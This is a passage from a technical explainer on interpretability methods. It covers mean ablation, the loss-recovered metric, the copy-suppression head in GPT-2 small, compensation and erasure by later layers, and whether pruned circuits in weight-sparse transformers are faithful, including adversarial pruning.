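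The mean can also depend on the dataset. Gao and colleagues average over their training data, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over altered versions of the task's inputs. A true learned bias has nearly the same mean on every dataset, so taking the mean from news articles and inserting it while the model processes computer code is a harder test than using the same texts for both.

### Loss recovered

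Researchers often condense the result into one number, the share of the damage from zeroing that another replacement avoids:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_replaced) / (L_zero − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the unchanged model, L_zero is the loss with the head's output set to zero, and L_replaced is the loss with the output replaced by a constant. In an invented example, L_full is 3.00, L_zero is 3.40, and replacing the output with its mean gives an L_replaced of 3.02. Loss recovered is then (3.40 − 3.02) / (3.40 − 3.00) = 0.38 / 0.40, or 95%.

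Now suppose that zeroing the head raises the loss only to 3.01. If replacing its output with the mean gives a loss of 3.001, the recovered share is 90%. A loss of 3.005 gives 50%, and 3.02 gives −100%. An error of 0.002 in measuring the loss after replacement shifts the result by half a percentage point in the first example but by 20 points in this one. The ratio means little when there is hardly any loss to recover. This is always the case for a switched-off head, so reporting the losses themselves, with their margins of error, is better for such heads.

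A high percentage doesn't prove that the head only supplies a constant, either. In the first example, using the mean still leaves the loss 0.02 higher than in the full model, which can be a lot for one head. *Copy Suppression* reports that, for all but one of the heads in layers 0 to 8 of GPT-2 small, replacing the head's direct contribution to the final scores with its mean raises the loss by less than 0.05. So a head that scores 95% could add a large constant and also do a smaller job that matters about as much as another head's entire contribution.

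### Copy suppression as a standard

*Copy Suppression* (2023) gives what its researchers believed was the most complete description yet of one component's role in a language model. The component, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict if the word has already appeared in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which helps the model predict "war" instead.

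The researchers first looked for evidence in the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the scores of all tokens would change if the head attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They then used the direction that predicts each token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of tokens, the strongest match was the token's own key.

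Another test checked the first result on real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. This is slightly below the 84.70% found from the weights for single tokens, which suggests that the earlier result mostly holds for tokens in context.

The second part of the evidence was an ablation that removes everything except the proposed mechanism:

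1. Take what the head writes from each source token, and keep only the part along the direction that predicts that token. Discard this part too if it would raise the token's score.
2. Do this only for the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next. Replace what the head writes from the others with its mean.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move, and compare this with replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its mean.

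The first step is a projection, but onto a different direction for each source token. The distance between predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The score is

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_mean

where D_kept is the average divergence with only the mechanism in place, and D_mean is the average divergence with the mean. The result was 76.9% over OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. For the 1% of predictions on which replacing the head with its mean has the largest effect, it was 88.1%.

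The weights indicated which part of the output should matter, and the ablation tested whether that part alone was enough on ordinary text. The ablation was needed because weights alone can't show how often a mechanism operates. The weights also help explain why that part of the output is enough, which an ablation alone can't do.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure, though. The mechanism explains 82% if the measure is the net change in loss instead of the KL divergence, but only 45% if it is the absolute change in loss. The same ablation also leaves over half of the effect in place for many other late heads that nobody claims are copy suppressors, so the true baseline is well above zero. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only the directions that predict the tokens in the text, without changing what the head writes. This explained 25%, or 61% after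 they allowed for related words and fitted two extra numbers for each token.

This score would not work for a learned bias, because it measures the effect relative to the mean and so leaves out any constant that the head adds. For a perfect learned bias, D_mean would be zero and the score undefined. A comparable test for a head that attends to the first token would calculate M x_1, where M is the OV matrix and x_1 is the first token's vector, scale it by the head's average attention to that token, and replace the head's output with the result. If the head is a learned bias, this should do about as little harm as replacing the output with its measured mean, and much less harm than replacing it with zero.

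### When later layers compensate

Later components can change what they do when an earlier one disappears. *Copy Suppression* studied this in the task with two names, where three heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name. After the researchers removed the output of these heads, later heads made up part of the loss. To measure a later head's share, they divided the change in its own contribution by the total change over all later components:

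share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_k (y_k − x_k)

x_c is the head's contribution to the gap between the two names' scores before the removal, and y_c is its contribution afterwards. Two copy-suppressing heads account for 39% of the compensation. They normally lower the score of the name that the three heads copy, so they have less to suppress once the three heads are removed. Other heads then attend more to the right name and copy it.

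This kind of compensation makes a head look less important than it is. It especially weakens the claim that a head is switched off, because the main evidence for that claim would be that zeroing the head does no harm. Harm from zeroing is easier to interpret because it is the harm that remains after any compensation.

One way to avoid compensation is to measure only the direct effect. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that map an item in a series to the next one, subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adds the replacement there, so the change can't affect later heads and MLPs. The conclusion can depend on which effect is measured. When the replacement values come from other inputs, succession accounts for 33% of the head's helpful behaviour by direct effect, but only 5.8% by indirect effect, which passes through later components.

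The direct effect is a poor measure for a learned bias, because a constant may be useful mainly to the layers in between.

### When a later head erases the write

Later layers can also remove a constant before it reaches the end of the model. Researchers found a clear case in gelu-4l, a small four-layer language model. The output of head 2 in layer 0 stays in the residual stream through layer 1. Six heads in layer 2 then write almost the opposite, and together they remove about 90% of it. This happened consistently on 300 texts from the training data.

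To check that the six heads respond to the first head, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the input to the value weights of every head in layer 2 and changed nothing else. The six heads then mostly stopped writing the opposite vector, and much more of the first head's output remained in the residual stream.

Erasing of this kind misleads direct logit attribution, a common method that multiplies a head's output by the unembedding to estimate how much the head adds to each token's final score. In gelu-4l, the early head appears by this method to help predict "Church" at the end of a sentence about the Seventh-day Adventist Church. But the head's score hardly changed when the researchers fed it unrelated text of the same length, so it can't have been supplying anything about Adventists. Its output seems to depend on a token's position, not on the words. Later heads had also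 removed most of that output from the residual stream before the unembedding was applied.

This early head is a good candidate for a nearly constant write that serves some purpose and is then removed to make room for other information. Suppose it writes 1 unit and later heads remove 0.9. Direct logit attribution counts the full unit. Zeroing the head leaves the later heads little to remove, so the final stream changes by only about 0.1. Any effect on the predictions beyond what that change explains must come from components that read the write before the later heads removed most of it. To find them, one would have to restore the write for one later component at a time.

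### Rare inputs and normalisation

Average loss can hide an effect that a head has on only a few tokens. An average increase of 0.02 could mean an increase of 0.02 at every token, or 2 at one token in a hundred and none elsewhere. *Copy Suppression* found that half of the head's loss-reducing effect came from 5% of its predictions. The head also worsened predictions almost as often as it improved them, and these effects cancel out in an average. It is therefore worth checking the tokens where the replacement changes the predictions most before concluding that a constant can replace a head.

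Removing a constant also affects normalisation, even if no later component reads its direction. Suppose a head's constant has a length of 5, and the rest of the stream has a length of 10 and is at right angles to it. Removing the constant reduces the total length from √125, or about 11.2, to 10, so the rest of the stream comes out of normalisation 12% larger. Replacing the output with its mean avoids this because it keeps the constant. A head could therefore show the same pattern as a learned bias just because its constant is long.

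Braun and colleagues found such a case in their decomposed model. One part of the attention output in layer 3, which they describe as a "bias", is connected to many later components. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, the original model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the other relevant parts of that output lowers this only to 0.498, but removing the bias-like part essentially destroys the prediction. They think this part probably just sets the typical size of later activations.

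Zeroing the head while keeping every normalisation's divisor at its original value separates the two effects. If the harm disappears, the constant mattered because its length affected the divisors. If the harm remains, some later component probably reads the direction.

### Pruned circuits that don't match the model

These problems get worse when researchers replace thousands of parts at once. Gao and colleagues do this to find circuits in their weight-sparse models, freezing every part outside the circuit at its mean. They argue that the circuits are sufficient because the model still does the task with everything else frozen, and necessary because it does the task very badly when they remove only the circuit.

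*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeats the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. It confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and that these circuits look easy to understand. But it also gives several reasons to doubt that the circuits show how the original model works.

In one experiment, a model was pruned for a nonsense task. After an opening such as "when leo went to the woods", it had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needs more nodes, but the original model presumably has no mechanism for that task at all.

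One head attends strongly to the name in the original model but equally to all tokens in the pruned model, because the circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that respond to names. Pruning also changes what some nodes respond to. For example, one node responds to male names in the original model but to female names in the pruned one.

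Another experiment tested whether circuits behave like the model on new inputs. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person, in this case "him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun from either name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits relied on the second name, so they failed completely when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it can't have relied on the second name alone.

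Normalisation explains part of the problem. Pruning reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up what is left. A few nodes can then have as much influence as many nodes in the full model. Keeping the normalisation divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It also improved their behaviour on new inputs in the larger of two models but made it worse in the smaller one.

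The main weakness of this challenge is that it doesn't use exactly the method it criticises. The author set removed nodes to zero instead of their means because this usually gave smaller circuits, but concedes that means might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter who appears to be one of the original researchers replied that they had generally found means to give smaller circuits. The commenter also called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning "very crisp". The results therefore cast doubt on pruning as a method, but they don't show that the circuits Gao and colleagues published are wrong. The list-closing circuit also has separate support, because it correctly predicted a mistake the unpruned model makes.

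Pruning is also a bad way to look for learned biases. If a node always has the same value, freezing it at its mean changes nothing, so the method will always leave it out of the circuit. The pruned model still contains the constant, but the circuit description omits it. The challenge write-up reports that many nodes that do harm when removed are missing from the circuits, and suggests that some of them may keep activations in their usual range, much like a constant bias. Pruning can also create constants. In the pronoun circuit, some MLP outputs have lost all their inputs and so always write the same value, although they may vary in the original model.

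Gao and colleagues tested their circuits on one task at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead, and points out that most methods for finding circuits study components only on inputs related to one behaviour.

### Removing parts in every combination

A second commenter on the challenge explains that pruning can find almost any circuit because, with enough nodes to choose from, the search can remove a set whose effects cancel in just the right way. The commenter proposes the remedy that Braun and colleagues use in training, where an adversary picks which of the supposedly unimportant parts to remove, instead of removing them all.

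Braun and colleagues tried both standards on the sentence "The princess lost her crown." Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They first searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" when everything else is gone, then for a set that also holds up against an adversary:

| | Simple pruning | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
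| Probability of "her" with only these | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| After random partial removal of the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| After adversarial removal of the rest | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other two use the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. All six also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that pruning has removed parts that favour other words. An adversary can make the prediction fail by restoring some of those parts without the ones that normally counteract them.

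The angle-bracket prompt provides a check that doesn't depend on the adversary. Under simple pruning, layer 1's attention output appears unnecessary, because removing its parts from the circuit leaves the probability of the closing bracket at about 1. With adversarial removal, the probability falls to 0.021. When Braun and colleagues removed the same parts from the original model at the relevant position, the probability fell from 0.547 to 0.015, which supports the adversarial result over the simple one.

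They also give a theoretical reason for the stricter standard. One could invent a separate component for every training text and choose its weights to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Each component would match the model perfectly on its text with all the others removed, but together they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The match would fail if some of the other components stayed in place, because their outputs would interfere.

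The right amount of adversarial pressure is unclear. Random interference from unused parts can add up, and a strong enough adversary can exploit it to break even a correct explanation. Braun and colleagues have no fully satisfactory answer but suggest asking which combinations of removals anyone would want to perform in practice. Even their set of 150 subcomponents loses some accuracy, giving a probability of 0.443 where the model gives 0.586.

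For a set of heads that supposedly supply learned biases, the corresponding test would replace some of them with their mean outputs, choosing the combination that does the most harm. Genuine learned biases should pass, because replacing one of them hardly changes the residual stream, whatever the others do. Heads A and B from the superposition example would fail, because replacing only one of them does harm even though replacing both does not.
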